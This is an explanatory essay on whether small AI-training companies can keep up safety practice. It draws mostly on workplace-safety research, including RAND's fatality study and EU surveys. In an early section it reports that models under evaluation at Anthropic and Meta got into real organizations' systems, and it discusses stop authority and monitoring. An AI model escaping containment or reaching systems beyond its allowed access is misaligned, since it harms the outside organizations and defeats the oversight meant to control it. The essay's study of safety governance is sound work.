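# Can very small teams that train capable AI models sustain real safety practice?

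## Small AI teams and what safety practice requires of them

AI developers train a large language model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. The best-known developers, such as OpenAI and Google, have thousands of engineers, but some newer companies with a few dozen people also train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The paper lists 23 individual authors and the team of a data supplier. Sixteen of the 23 are from Arcee AI, a San Francisco company of thirty people by VentureBeat's count, and the other seven are from a partner firm, Prime Intellect.

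Arcee is not the only small AI team. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, has roughly 50 employees and about $8 billion in funding but has not released a model, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). The startup Mirendil (2026) reports that a single researcher, working with AI agents (programs that write code and run experiments largely by themselves), trained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing.

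Aviation, medicine and offshore drilling manage their hazards with specialists, written procedures and inspectors. An AI company with thirty employees may have plenty of money, but it has few people to spare for this work. Can it still manage its hazards?

### Terms

A small AI team is a company or group with fewer than about 100 staff that trains its own general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. A very small team has about 50 or fewer. The 50-person cutoff is similar to one that workplace safety researchers use. According to *Small Business Safety and Health*, an overview by the CDC, the US public health agency, a business counts as small for most research purposes if it has fewer than 50 employees.

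A capable model is a general-purpose model close enough to the strongest available that misuse, theft or loss of control could seriously harm outsiders. Lawmakers often set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model (measured in FLOP), because compute is easier to measure than danger. Neither compute nor parameter count is enough to determine whether a model is capable, and a team's models can become capable quickly. When Thinking Machines Lab released its model Inkling in July 2026, it was competing on customization rather than trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks. But it was already training more powerful successors, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. A company that waits until its model is capable to build any safety practice will probably be late.

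Safety practice is the recurring work of finding hazards, reducing them, recording decisions, learning from incidents and stopping work when needed. A policy that a company publishes at launch and then forgets doesn't qualify. Safety culture is the shared habits that determine whether people report problems and whether managers act on them. It is harder to observe than practice, and a company with a bad culture can still have good paperwork.

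### Ten duties

For a team with a capable model, safety practice comes down to roughly ten duties.

1. Hazard analysis: the team works out how its model could hurt people, how likely each route is and how bad the result would be.
2. Dangerous-capability evaluation: the team tests whether the model gives real help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
3. External testing: an organization independent of the developer evaluates the model.
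4. Safeguards against misuse: the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters what goes in and out, and cuts off abusive users. Open weights, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, put most of these controls in the user's hands.
5. Protection of model weights: the team keeps thieves, including its own insiders, from copying a model it has not chosen to publish.
6. Containment and monitoring of training runs: the team keeps a model in training or testing away from outside systems, and watches what it does.
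7. Documentation: the team records what it built, what it tested, what it decided and why. The most demanding form is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
8. Incident reporting: when something goes wrong, the team tells the people who need to know and works out the cause.
9. Protected channels for concerns: staff can raise a problem, inside the company or outside it, without losing their jobs.
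10. Stop authority: a named person or body can halt work or a release against the wishes of those who run the project.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, covers much of this ground in its chapter on safety and security. The European Commission considers that chapter relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. But the chapter's duties exist because of the harm a capable model could do, and that harm is no smaller when a small team trains the model.

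Two of the ten, containment and stop authority, have already come up in practice, though they may sound theoretical to a newcomer. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed cases in which a model under evaluation got into the systems of real organizations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is attempting real oversight. That seems about right, since requesting a delay is milder than refusing a release.

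### Why size could count against a small team

The most obvious problem is money and labor, because fixed costs are about the same whatever the size of the organization and so take up a larger share of a small one's resources. Having one person watch a training run at all hours means covering 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting sick leave or holidays. They make up 14% of a staff of thirty and about 0.1% of a staff of four thousand. Written policy also requires a fixed amount of work. OpenAI maintains two overlapping documents, an older Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relies on the computing thresholds in the law. Somebody has to read the law, draft such a document and keep it current, and that work does not shrink in proportion to the staff.

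Some safety costs grow with the size of the training run. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing during development, which eWeek argues raises the barrier to entry for everyone else. But a 20% increase is the same share of a small run as of a large one. Small teams are burdened more by having to build the monitor and having no spare money to pay for it. Arcee, for example, spent nearly half of all the money it had ever raised on the single run that produced its largest model, VentureBeat reports.

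Whether a company can cover fixed costs also depends more on its budget than on its headcount. A company of fifty with billions of dollars can buy most of the tests on the market. Poorer companies can split some costs through shared infrastructure, meaning tools, staff, facilities or services that several organizations use. Attention is harder to buy, because someone inside the company must choose what to test, read the results and act on them. The CDC lists heavier demands on managers' time among the typical problems of small businesses.

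Small teams also have trouble separating duties. Accountants have long held that whoever approves a payment should not also balance the books, because one person cannot independently check their own work. For the same reason, a researcher who has spent six months on a model is a poor judge of whether it is ready. A large company can put the builder and the checker in different departments under different managers, but in a team of thirty they may sit together, work for the same founder and both have a stake in the launch. Protected reporting channels are also less effective in a company that size, because a description of the problem often identifies the only person who could have noticed it.

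Mirendil's project is an extreme case. *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed the failures, while the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. Agents may well reduce the safety work that a team must do whatever its size, by drafting records or rerunning tests overnight. It's less clear that they can supply a second opinion. If the person building a model also writes the checking agent's instructions and decides whether to believe its answer, that person is still checking their own work. Separating builders from checkers is much easier at the top of a company, because a committee with the power to stop a release needs only a handful of people, and they don't have to be employees.

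A small team can also rely on conversation instead of written records. Everyone knows why the team dropped a certain dataset, or which test gave an odd result in March, so no one writes it down. The knowledge is lost when people leave or forget, and the team has no record to show an outsider who asks for proof. The blogger Willison (2026) found that the model card for Inkling, the public summary of the model and its testing, was much shorter than those of other US labs, and that the accompanying notes on training data were nearly empty. Inkling's developers may keep fuller records privately.

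Small teams can write excellent records when they want to. Sirovatka and colleagues explain how a text pattern for splitting up long numbers could stall on a single document for minutes, what they replaced it with, and why the fix required no retraining. Engineers elsewhere will read and use that explanation. A note that the company went ahead with a release despite two people's doubts has no such audience, and it could embarrass its author. So informality may do most damage to the records that safety needs. Those records may also need to outlast the company. Companies that sign the transparency part of the EU code promise to keep their model documentation for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but CDC reports that only 44% of new small businesses in the United States last four years.

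### The case for small teams

There is a respectable argument that all of this has things backwards, and that small teams should be the safer ones.

In a company of thirty, most of the technical staff know which run is under way, who changed the settings last night and what broke. Many hazards in large organizations arise when one department changes something and doesn't tell another that depends on it. A small team has fewer of these dependencies between departments. The person who finds a fault often has the access to fix it and remembers the last time it happened. A team with one model and few customers also has less to keep track of than a company with dozens of products. Its weights may be easier to guard from insiders, because there are fewer employees with access whom a thief could bribe or trick.

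Bad news also passes through fewer people in a small team, where the founder may be in the room when a test fails. Managers tend to soften warnings as they pass them upward, and they don't pass on some at all. If each layer of management passes on 80% of serious warnings, one layer delivers 80% to the top and four layers deliver about 41% (0.8⁴). These figures are invented, and real managers don't filter at random, but it is hard to dispute that fewer warnings get through when there are more layers.

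The founder of a thirty-person company can call off a release within hours. At a large company, changing a release date means talking to sales, legal, investor relations and whoever promised the product to a customer. The CDC lists a manager-centered culture, in which the owner sets the tone for everyone, among the features that distinguish small businesses from large ones. This is an advantage if the owner cares about safety, because there is no middle management to win over and new staff learn what matters by watching the owner.

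The record of the big laboratories gives this argument some support. Anthropic and Meta had far more people available for safety work than Arcee has, and models still escaped their test environments. I think these incidents are weak evidence for ranking the companies, though, because the large laboratories run stronger models and have more people looking for problems, so they would have more to disclose even if they were more careful.

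Both accounts of small teams depend on the founder. Visibility, short lines of communication and speed help when the founder wants to hear about a problem. When a warning threatens the launch, the same founder can overrule it or fire whoever raised it just as quickly, and a small company may have nobody with the standing to object. Evidence on how small organizations treat safety objections that cost the owner money would decide between the two accounts.

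### Evidence from other industries

Much of the data on company size and safety covers injuries to workers. Smaller businesses tend to have higher rates of injury and illness than larger ones, and CDC notes that they often lack resources for safety and have fewer employees to sit on safety committees. This looks a lot like the effects of fixed costs and weak separation of duties in ordinary firms.

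Injury rates are only partial evidence about AI, mainly because they cover the people who do the work. Workers can see many of the hazards, they can complain or quit, and their employer usually bears some of the cost of injuries through insurance and compensation. A patient whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack has no comparable influence over the company that trained the model. Because that company's staff work at desks, it could go a decade without an injury while releasing something dangerous.

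Injury rates also mostly reflect frequent, small accidents such as falls and strains, and preventing those is little evidence that an organization can prevent a rare catastrophe. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven people, after seven years without an injury serious enough to make a worker miss a shift.

Age and money also complicate the comparison. Most new businesses are small, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from youth or financial trouble. CDC cites one research team that found that businesses that lasted five years had less than half the annual injury rate of those that lasted two. Small AI teams are nearly all young, which is a bad sign, but some have plenty of money.

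A small AI team also can't learn much from its own clean record. If each release carries the same independent risk of disaster, five releases without one can't rule out a risk as high as 45% per release at the usual 95% confidence level, though nobody believes the true figure is that high.

Inquiries into rare, severe accidents provide some of the information missing from the injury tables. After OceanGate's submersible imploded in 2023, and after a trial of TeGenero's experimental drug put six healthy volunteers in intensive care in 2006, investigators could ask who had known of the danger, which checks the company had skipped or relied on, and who had the power to stop the work. These cases are biased too, because few people investigate a small company where an engineer objected, the founder listened and no accident followed. The inquiries can therefore show how a small organization fails,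 but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

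## Deaths at work by size of site and size of firm: the RAND study

Estimating how often small organizations have fatal accidents requires records from thousands of organizations. John Mendeloff, Christopher Nelson, Kilkon Ko and Amelia Haviland assembled such records for *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006), a study for the American research organization RAND. The records covered 17,481 deaths that federal and state inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) system investigated between 1992 and 2001.

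The RAND study's main contribution was to separate the size of the site from the size of the firm. An establishment is a single work site, and a firm is the company that owns it. A machine shop with fifteen workers may be an entire family business or one of eighty branches of a manufacturer with 5,000 employees. Both shops are the same size as establishments, but the branch also has a head office and perhaps a safety manager in another city.

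It was reasonable to expect the family business to be more dangerous. Insurers adjust a large firm's premiums to its own accident record but charge a very small firm roughly the average for its trade, so the small firm saves little by preventing injuries. OSHA also fines small firms less. Other reasons, such as a lack of safety staff, apply to small sites whoever owns them. RAND cites a survey from the early 1980s in which 2% of sites with 8 to 99 workers employed safety or industrial hygiene staff, compared with 59% of sites with 500 or more.

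### Why RAND counted deaths

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they would normally make better statistics, but the injury figures for small workplaces look odd. Sites with fewer than 20 workers have the highest death rates, yet in the federal injury survey they usually have the lowest rate of injuries that lead to time off or restricted duties.

Small employers leaving more injuries off the record is a likelier explanation than small workplaces having different accidents, with fewer sprains and more electrocutions. A badly cut hand is much easier to leave out than a death. RAND did find that electrocutions made up a somewhat larger share of deaths at small sites, but never more than 10% of the deaths in a sector, which is too few to explain much.

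California requires employers to report serious injuries as well as deaths, and its records fit this account. Sites with fewer than 20 workers had 52% of the reported deaths but only 38% of the reported hospitalizations. A 1995 study of Michigan workplaces by Oleinick, Gluck and Guire, which RAND reviews, is also consistent with it. Small sites had younger workers and did more construction work, which should have meant more injuries, yet they reported fewer minor ones.

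Later research has measured the missing reports more directly. Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016), in *Establishment Characteristics in Injury Underreporting*, matched nine years of compensation claims in Washington State to the federal survey and estimated that employers had reported about 70% of the claims that belonged in it. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percentage of claims reported in the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives 69% for sites with up to 10 workers, 61% for sites with 11 to 49, and 86% for sites with 1,000 or more. This gap would make the smallest sites look about 20% safer than they are, relative to the largest. That is too little to explain how the sites with the worst death rates could have the best injury rates, though injuries for which nobody filed a claim are missing from both sources. In construction, Dong, Fujimoto and colleagues (2011),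 in *Injury Underreporting Among Small Establishments in the Construction Industry*, compared five national data sources and found that small establishments were the most likely to under-report.

### How the rates vary

For each death, the OSHA inspector recorded how many people worked at the site and how many the employer had in total. The Census Bureau gave RAND a table of how many Americans worked in each combination of site size and firm size. RAND divided the deaths by the number of workers to get a death rate for each combination. It left out most highway crashes and assaults, which OSHA rarely investigates, and kept construction out of the main comparisons.

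Site size and firm size both seem to matter when considered separately. In manufacturing, the annual death rate per 100,000 workers fell from 8.13 at sites with fewer than 20 workers to 1.10 at sites with 1,000 or more. By firm size, it fell almost as much, from 7.06 to 1.30. But a firm with fifteen workers can only have small sites, so the firm-size figures partly reflect site size, and the full table separates the two.

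| Firm size (workers) | Sites with 1–19 | Sites with 20–49 | Sites with 50–99 | Sites with 100–249 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 6.87 | | | |
| 20–49 | 33.14 | 2.34 | | |
| 50–99 | 25.79 | 5.86 | 2.45 | |
| 100–249 | 21.35 | 4.37 | 2.66 | 2.30 |
| 250–499 | 14.65 | 3.77 | 3.14 | 1.96 |
| 500–999 | 22.24 | 3.84 | 3.14 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 or more | 7.71 | 2.29 | 2.39 | 1.42 |

*Deaths per 100,000 manufacturing workers a year, 1992–2001.*

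Each row compares sites within firms of the same size, and in every row the smallest sites have by far the highest death rate. Each column compares sites of the same size, and there smaller firms do not consistently have higher rates. Among sites with fewer than 20 workers, those belonging to the smallest firms had the lowest rate. Those owned by firms with 20 to 999 workers had the highest, roughly two to five times the rate of similar sites in smaller or larger firms. Outside construction, these sites had 1,145 deaths in ten years. RAND estimates that more than two-thirds of those deaths would have been avoided if the sites had matched the rates of small sites in the smallest or largest firms.

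Logging, which is classed as manufacturing in the statistics, accounts for many of the deaths in the smallest firms. Excluding it lowers their rate from 6.87 to 3.34, while the rate for small sites in firms with 20 to 49 workers is still 21.69. The mid-sized firms' disadvantage relative to the smallest firms is then larger than the headline "two to five times".

When a site and its firm fall in the same size band, the firm usually has only that one site. The smallest of these single-site firms did well compared with other small sites, but their death rate was above the sector's average in all five of the main sectors. RAND (2006) therefore went too far, in their case, when it announced the study by describing small, single-location workplaces as "among the safest places to work".

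| Sector | All workers | Sites with 1–19, firms with 1–19 | Sites with 1–19, firms with 20–999 | Sites with 1–19, firms with 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.32 | 6.87 | 14.65–33.14 | 7.71 |
| Transport and utilities | 2.86 | 5.09 | 8.07–17.66 | 6.82 |
| Wholesale | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.77–4.33 | 0.96 |
| Retail | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.22 |
| Services | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.66–3.11 | 1.10 |

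*Deaths per 100,000 workers a year, 1992–2001. Ranges cover the five size bands between 20 and 999.*

Firms with 20 to 49 workers on one site had death rates closer to the average. Their rates of 2.34 in manufacturing and 0.47 in services were almost exactly the average for each sector, but in transport and utilities their rate was 3.81, against an average of 2.86.

### Owners on site

RAND had expected larger firms to be safer at any given site size, but they mostly weren't. The financial incentives may be weaker than economists assume, or a firm with many sites may find it costly to keep track of each one. Neither idea explains why the smallest firms did better at small sites but generally did worst at sites with more than 250 workers.

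The only explanation Mendeloff and his coauthors could think of was that an owner might be present. An owner may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager does, and in a shop of fifteen people the owner can see most of what goes on. In a plant of 400, the owner has less influence over what happens on the floor. A small branch of a mid-sized firm would then be at a disadvantage, because it has no owner on site and its parent may be too small to run a proper safety department.

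This is plausible, but RAND calls it speculative. RAND had no data on where the owners were and no earlier evidence that an owner's presence improves safety. Founders of small AI teams often work alongside their staff too, but that may do little to protect people outside the team whom a capable model could hurt.

Safety violations may also contribute to the high death rates at small sites. In *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?*, a short summary of the research, Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006) attribute most of the difference in death rates to greater noncompliance at small workplaces. In the full study, they attribute only some of it to noncompliance, which is a safer claim. At sites of every size, inspectors cited serious violations after most manufacturing deaths, but those violations did not necessarily cause the deaths. Judging how much they mattered would also require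 knowing how common violations were at similar sites where nobody died.

### What the data cannot establish

Small sites may do more dangerous work. A steel mill with 50 workers probably does different work from one with 1,000, even if both have the same industry code. RAND compared sites within 29 narrower industries, and the smallest sites had a death rate above the industry average in all of them. In shipyards, the rate was 119 per 100,000 at sites with fewer than 20 workers and 8 at sites with 1,000 or more. Across manufacturing as a whole, RAND puts the death rate at the smallest sites at up to ten times the rate at the largest, but the median ratio was five to one in the detailed manufacturing industries where the smallest sites had the highest rate. Differences between industries therefore explain some of the gap between small and large sites, and finer categories might explain more.

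Large companies might also spin off hazardous operations to limit their liability, which would make small firms look dangerous even if their size didn't cause the deaths. RAND found little sign of this. Death rates at small sites had, if anything, improved relative to those at large sites since the 1980s.

The finding about mid-sized firms depends on inspectors having recorded the sizes of both site and firm correctly, and nobody checked the figures that companies gave them. Few people work in these combinations of site and firm size. The published rates imply that small manufacturing sites owned by firms with 20 to 49 workers employed only about 24,000 people and had 80 deaths, while single-site firms of that size employed about 1.3 million and had 314 deaths. If inspectors had wrongly counted 40 of the single-site firms' deaths in the small-site group, correcting the error would halve the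 small sites' rate of 33.14 but raise the single-site firms' rate only from 2.34 to about 2.6.

This kind of error can be severe in construction, where OSHA counts the workers at a building site but the Census Bureau counts the workers attached to an office. Combining the two counts gives an absurdly high rate of 1,507 deaths per 100,000 for small sites in construction firms with 20 to 49 workers. Factories don't move, so the error should be much smaller there, though some may remain.

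RAND ran a separate analysis that avoids the mismatch. It took both the deaths and the workforce figures from OSHA's files, using manufacturing inspections from 1984 to 1995, and controlled for union membership and location. Small sites were again more dangerous, and at a given site size the smallest firms again had the lowest risk. But firms with 1,000 or more workers no longer had a similarly low risk. At the smallest sites, workers in these large firms had almost six times the risk of workers in the smallest firms. I would therefore put most weight on the finding that small sites are more dangerous, somewhat less on the finding that small independent firms are safer, and least on the exact amount of extra risk at sites owned by mid-sized firms.

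### Other studies

Other studies have found similar results on site size. In 1990, Mendeloff and Betsy Kagey examined more than 14,000 earlier OSHA investigations and found that the death rate at the smallest sites was about four times the rate at the largest. Their study used the same kind of records as the RAND study, so the two are not fully independent. In a survey of about 2,000 British workplaces, Fenn and Ashby found that doubling the number of employees at a site was associated with a third fewer reported injuries.

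There is less research on firm size, and its findings are more mixed. In a 1995 study of British manufacturing, Nichols, Dennis and Guy found that independent sites had fewer major injuries than sites belonging to larger firms. RAND later found a similar pattern for deaths, but it warns that the numbers in the 1995 study were small and that the comparison did not account for differences between industries. A much older study of 53 American steel mills found that disabling injuries fell as either the mill or the firm grew.

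*Small Is Not Always Beautiful*, a Danish study by Sørensen, Hasle and colleagues, found that physical working conditions got steadily worse as privately owned companies got smaller. It surveyed a random sample of employees, so it didn't rely on employers' reports. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working life, breaks down Danish results for private companies. Small companies were worse, at least weakly, on ten of 19 physical and chemical measures and better on none. On psychological and social conditions, they were better on seven of 15 measures and worse on none. Three of the four accident measures showed no relationship with size. These results don't contradict RAND's, since bad conditions and deaths are different outcomes and the comparison is with companies of all sizes, but they make it harder to believe that small independent firms are safe in general.

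*Analysis of Falls from Height Variables in Occupational Accidents* also found a gap between minor and fatal accidents. Very small companies had 19% of the recorded falls but 31% of the fatal ones. Their workers may fall from more dangerous places, or the companies may report fewer of their nonfatal falls.

### What a firm of thirty can learn from its own record

RAND needed a decade of nationwide data on deaths to find these patterns, and some of its groups still had only a few dozen deaths. A single small firm has almost no data of its own to learn from.

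A firm with 30 workers and a death rate of 5 per 100,000 workers a year, which is high for manufacturing as a whole but not for its smallest firms, should expect 30 × 5/100,000 = 0.0015 deaths a year, or one in about 667 years. If the firm were ten times as dangerous, it should still expect only one death in about 67 years. The chance of a decade without a death is 98.5% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. An owner who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after ten years without a death, be about 53% confident that the firm had the lower rate. To rule out a rate as high as 5 per 100,000 with the usual 95% confidence, the firm would need about 2,000 years without a death.

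A company with 30,000 workers would expect one or two deaths a year at the lower rate and fifteen at the higher one, so it could usually tell within a year which rate it had.

Injuries happen often enough to count, but a small firm's injury rate is still a poor measure of its safety. RAND estimates that a workplace of 20 with a typical injury rate has about one injury a year that makes someone miss work or restricts the work they can do. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) uses 17 years of construction data to study the standard American injury rate, which counts injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work. A firm of 30 takes more than three years to work that many hours, and one injury in that time is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. The paper also found no discernible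 link between companies' injury rates and their deaths.

Small firms therefore have to learn from other firms' accidents. A thousand firms of 30 workers, each with a rate of 5 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, would have about 15 deaths in a decade. At least 985 of the firms would have none and could easily conclude that they had the hazard under control. If someone investigated the 15 deaths and passed the findings on, all the firms could learn how people in their trade die.

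Italy has kept a national database of this kind since 2002. *The Italian National Surveillance System for Occupational Injuries* covers 4,874 people who died at work between 2002 and 2016, excluding traffic deaths, and classifies what each was doing and what went wrong. More than a third of the fatal accidents happened in very small construction and agricultural businesses. Falls from height were the most common cause. About 16% of the deaths involved vehicles leaving their route and overturning, so the database contains hundreds of cases of a fatal accident that a farm with three workers may never have.

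RAND proposed a simpler approach for the United States, in which OSHA would send employers short accounts of recent deaths at workplaces like theirs, including the causes and any rules broken. Preparing and mailing the accounts to a million employers might cost the government $1 million to $2 million. How much employers would spend in response is unknown, so RAND suggested a pilot in a few states to find out.

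Proving that the mailings saved lives would be hard. RAND thought a 3–5% reduction in deaths was plausible, but a trial with 20 million workers in each group would have only a 22% chance of detecting a 5% reduction at the usual significance level. The pilot would do better to check whether employers had fixed the hazards described in the accounts they received.

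## How small firms manage hazards, and what improves it

A bulletin about a death at another company helps only if a reader looks for the same hazard at their own firm and fixes it. It is hard to tell from accident statistics whether small firms do this. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, commissioned a project called SESAME (Safe Small and Micro Enterprises), whose researchers investigated the question between 2014 and 2017. Walters, Wadsworth and colleagues (2018) summarized the project in *Safety and Health in micro and small enterprises in the EU*.

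The researchers visited 162 firms with fewer than 50 employees in nine countries, including Sweden, Romania and the UK. The firms ranged from farms and haulage companies to restaurants and dental practices. At each one, the researchers watched the work and interviewed the owner-manager and a worker. They did 362 interviews in all. Earlier research had mostly covered the owners' perspective.

Firms with something to hide rarely agree to be studied. Those that did agree tended to be well established, with permanent staff and customers who came for quality rather than the lowest price. The results therefore probably overstate how well small firms manage hazards.

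### Relying on common sense

People in most of the firms knew about some of their hazards, mainly visible ones that cause immediate injury. They were much less aware of harm that builds up over years, and some didn't recognize stress as a hazard at all. They often saw the most common dangers as part of the job, such as hard physical labor in tough conditions on farms. Both owners and workers said the way to deal with such dangers was "common sense".

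When a firm relies on common sense for safety, an injury looks like the worker's own failure to use it. The people interviewed tended to look for the person who had made a mistake, and few thought of accidents as having several causes, such as a worn machine, a tight deadline and a new employee. Walters and colleagues argue that blaming individuals moves responsibility from the employer, who has it by law, to workers who often can't change the equipment or the schedule.

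Most of these firms reacted to problems instead of looking for them. Owners and workers neglected even serious accident risks if they had never seen such an accident themselves, and tended to overestimate how well they controlled the risks.

Relations inside the firms were mostly good. A worker at a French care home described a manager who was "accessible at any time of the day", and many owners spoke of their workers as family. Both sides often thought a safety committee or formal meeting was unnecessary, or even awkward, when everyone knew each other.

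Owners who still did some of the production work were sometimes better at understanding what their workers faced and acting on their suggestions, which gives some support to the RAND study's guess that an owner's presence makes a small site safer. But people who work side by side also come to see hazards in the same way. If the owner thinks a machine is safe, the workers may well think so too, and then nobody has a concern to raise. It's also hard to tell from one interview how freely a worker would speak up if the owner disagreed. The researchers acknowledged that their methods were not detailed enough to settle this.

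For most owners, safety was a minor issue compared with staying in business. Many wanted to compete on quality and keep loyal staff, but customers pushed them towards longer hours and lower prices, and owners cut back on whatever seemed least connected to the core business.

### Assessments that nobody uses

European law requires employers to assess the risks of their work. Many of the SESAME firms had no written assessment, and many others rarely used theirs because they had produced it only to satisfy the law. Smaller firms were less likely to manage hazards systematically. Construction and transport firms did better at every size, partly because their customers or industry rules required a systematic approach.

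Hiring a consultant did not always help. In Romania, where employers must use outside safety services and tend to see inspectors as punitive, the services often did only the minimum needed for compliance, and owners then left safety to the consultants. In other firms, outside services brought improvements well beyond the legal minimum, mostly when the owner took an active interest. A small AI team that buys safety tests from a good outside laboratory could have the same problem as the Romanian firms if nobody in the company acts on the results.

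SESAME also found that owners of small firms resist risk assessment partly because they see themselves as decent people who look after their workers, and being asked to list the dangers in their own workshop can feel like an accusation of negligence. Making the form shorter or free won't remove that objection. An adviser who starts with the work and how to make it easier may have a better chance than one who starts with a list of faults.

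### Small firms that did well

Walters and colleagues sorted the firms into three types. Learners dealt with hazards without having to be forced, and some regarded safety as part of how they did business. Reactors rarely acted on their own initiative but would act when an inspector, a customer or another owner suggested it. Avoiders kept away from regulators and advisers as far as they could.

The learners tended to have more money, better-educated owners and staff, and more contact with regulators. Their owners also cared about safety and involved the workers in it. These advantages usually came together, so the visits can't show how much an owner who cared about safety could achieve without the money.

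Walters and colleagues describe two care homes that built some safety expertise without hiring a specialist. In a French home for elderly people, a care assistant began helping the manager with risk prevention, took a course and then trained the other staff. A Belgian children's home had many accidents and incidents, mostly caused by the children's behavior. Its outside safety service advised it to appoint somebody internally, so the head of a unit trained as a prevention adviser and began analyzing risks. Both people kept doing care work, so they knew what their colleagues were dealing with. The researchers rated risk control at both homes as medium to high.

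These were the only two firms in the health and social care group with an employee officially assigned to help with safety. The Belgian home acted only after an outside adviser had looked at its accident record, so it illustrates good advice as much as good management.

Care firms were generally much better at assessing risks to their clients than risks to their staff. Inspectors responsible for client safety came far more often than labor inspectors, and many firms could not keep operating without their approval. Some of the measures they required also protected staff. Managers already cared about their clients, so inspection doesn't fully explain the difference. But despite being small and having tight budgets, these firms did pay attention to the hazards that could get them closed down.

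### How many workplaces assess their risks

The SESAME firms were not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common good practice is. EU-OSHA's regular survey of European workplaces, ESENER, is better suited to that. It covers workplaces with five or more employees, and interviewers question the person who knows most about safety at each one surveyed. The latest round, in 2024, covered 41,458 workplaces in 30 countries.

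EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises* reports that 76% of workplaces in the EU regularly assess their risks, and that larger ones are more likely to do so. In the previous round, 70% of workplaces with 5 to 9 employees did regular assessments, compared with 79% of those with 10 to 49, 91% of those with 50 to 249 and 95% of those with 250 or more (Howard, Antczak and Albertsen, 2022, *Third European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks (ESENER 2019)*). In information and communication, the sector that includes software companies, the figure was only 61% across all sizes.

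Most workplaces that assess their risks put the results in writing. In 20 of the 33 countries in the 2019 survey, more than 90% of these workplaces had a written assessment, though in Luxembourg only 71% did. Given what the SESAME researchers saw, a fair number of these documents probably go unread.

Outside providers carried out 47% of risk assessments in 2019, and the workplace's own staff did 42%. The split varied widely by country. In the 2024 survey, staff mainly did the work themselves in 84% of Swedish workplaces that assessed their risks, but in only 6% of Spanish ones and 7% of Slovenian ones. Yet Spain and Slovenia had some of the highest rates of regular assessment in Europe, at 95% and 92%. So a country can have assessments almost everywhere even if the staff know how to do one in very few workplaces.

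Swedish law requires companies with five or more employees to appoint a safety representative, who can get training and often help from a union. This suggests that small size alone does not prevent a workplace from doing its own risk assessment. EU-OSHA believes any establishment should be able to do a basic assessment with its own staff.

Across the EU, 62% of workplaces used an outside provider for some of their safety work in 2024. Small workplaces were less likely to do so than larger ones, even though they lack specialists of their own.

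Owners of small workplaces that skip risk assessments usually say they see no need for them, rather than citing cost or effort. Among workplaces that did not regularly assess their risks, 80% said they already knew the hazards and 78% said they had no major problems. The smallest workplaces were less likely than larger ones to complain that the procedure was too burdensome, though an owner who has never tried one may not know how much work it is.

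Could these owners be right that they have few problems? Small workplaces certainly report fewer hazards.

| Share of workplaces that report | 5–9 employees | 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged sitting | 51% | 87% |
| Repetitive hand or arm movements | 62% | 74% |
| Time pressure | 39% | 67% |

*EU workplaces, 2019.*

Howard and colleagues take the gap as a sign that small workplaces overlook some of their risks. Part of the gap has a more innocent explanation, which is that a large workplace has more kinds of jobs and so is more likely to have at least one person exposed to any given hazard. Suppose one worker in ten sits for most of the day and these workers are spread at random. A workplace of seven would have a 52% chance of employing at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁷), and a workplace of 300 would almost certainly have some.

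But the share of the smallest workplaces reporting repetitive movements rose from 45% in 2014 to 62% in 2019, and their work probably didn't change that much in five years. Many had probably failed to notice the problem in 2014 or to think of it as a hazard. The high death rates at small sites also make it unlikely that owners who see no major problems are generally right.

### Inspection and size in two American surveys

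An inspection might prompt owners to notice hazards they have overlooked. Two surveys of small American firms, almost twenty years apart, examined whether firms that OSHA had inspected did more about safety.

*Safety activities in small businesses* (Sinclair and Cunningham, 2014) analyzed the second survey, from 2002, which was answered by the owners or operators of 722 firms with fewer than 250 employees. Each firm got one point for each of six activities it did, such as having written safety rules or covering safety in new staff training. Activities that cost little were the most common. In 82% of the firms, somebody checked the workplace for hazards from time to time, but only 23% of owners had attended safety training in the past year, and 9% had sent an employee.

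Sinclair and Cunningham then used multiple regression to estimate how strongly each factor is associated with the score when the other factors stay the same. The standardized coefficients put the factors on a common scale, so a larger number means a stronger association.

| Factor | Average score, out of six | Standardized coefficient | Variance explained by this factor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | 2.00 (1–9 employees), 2.94 (10–19), 3.36 (20–249) | 0.28 | 7.0% |
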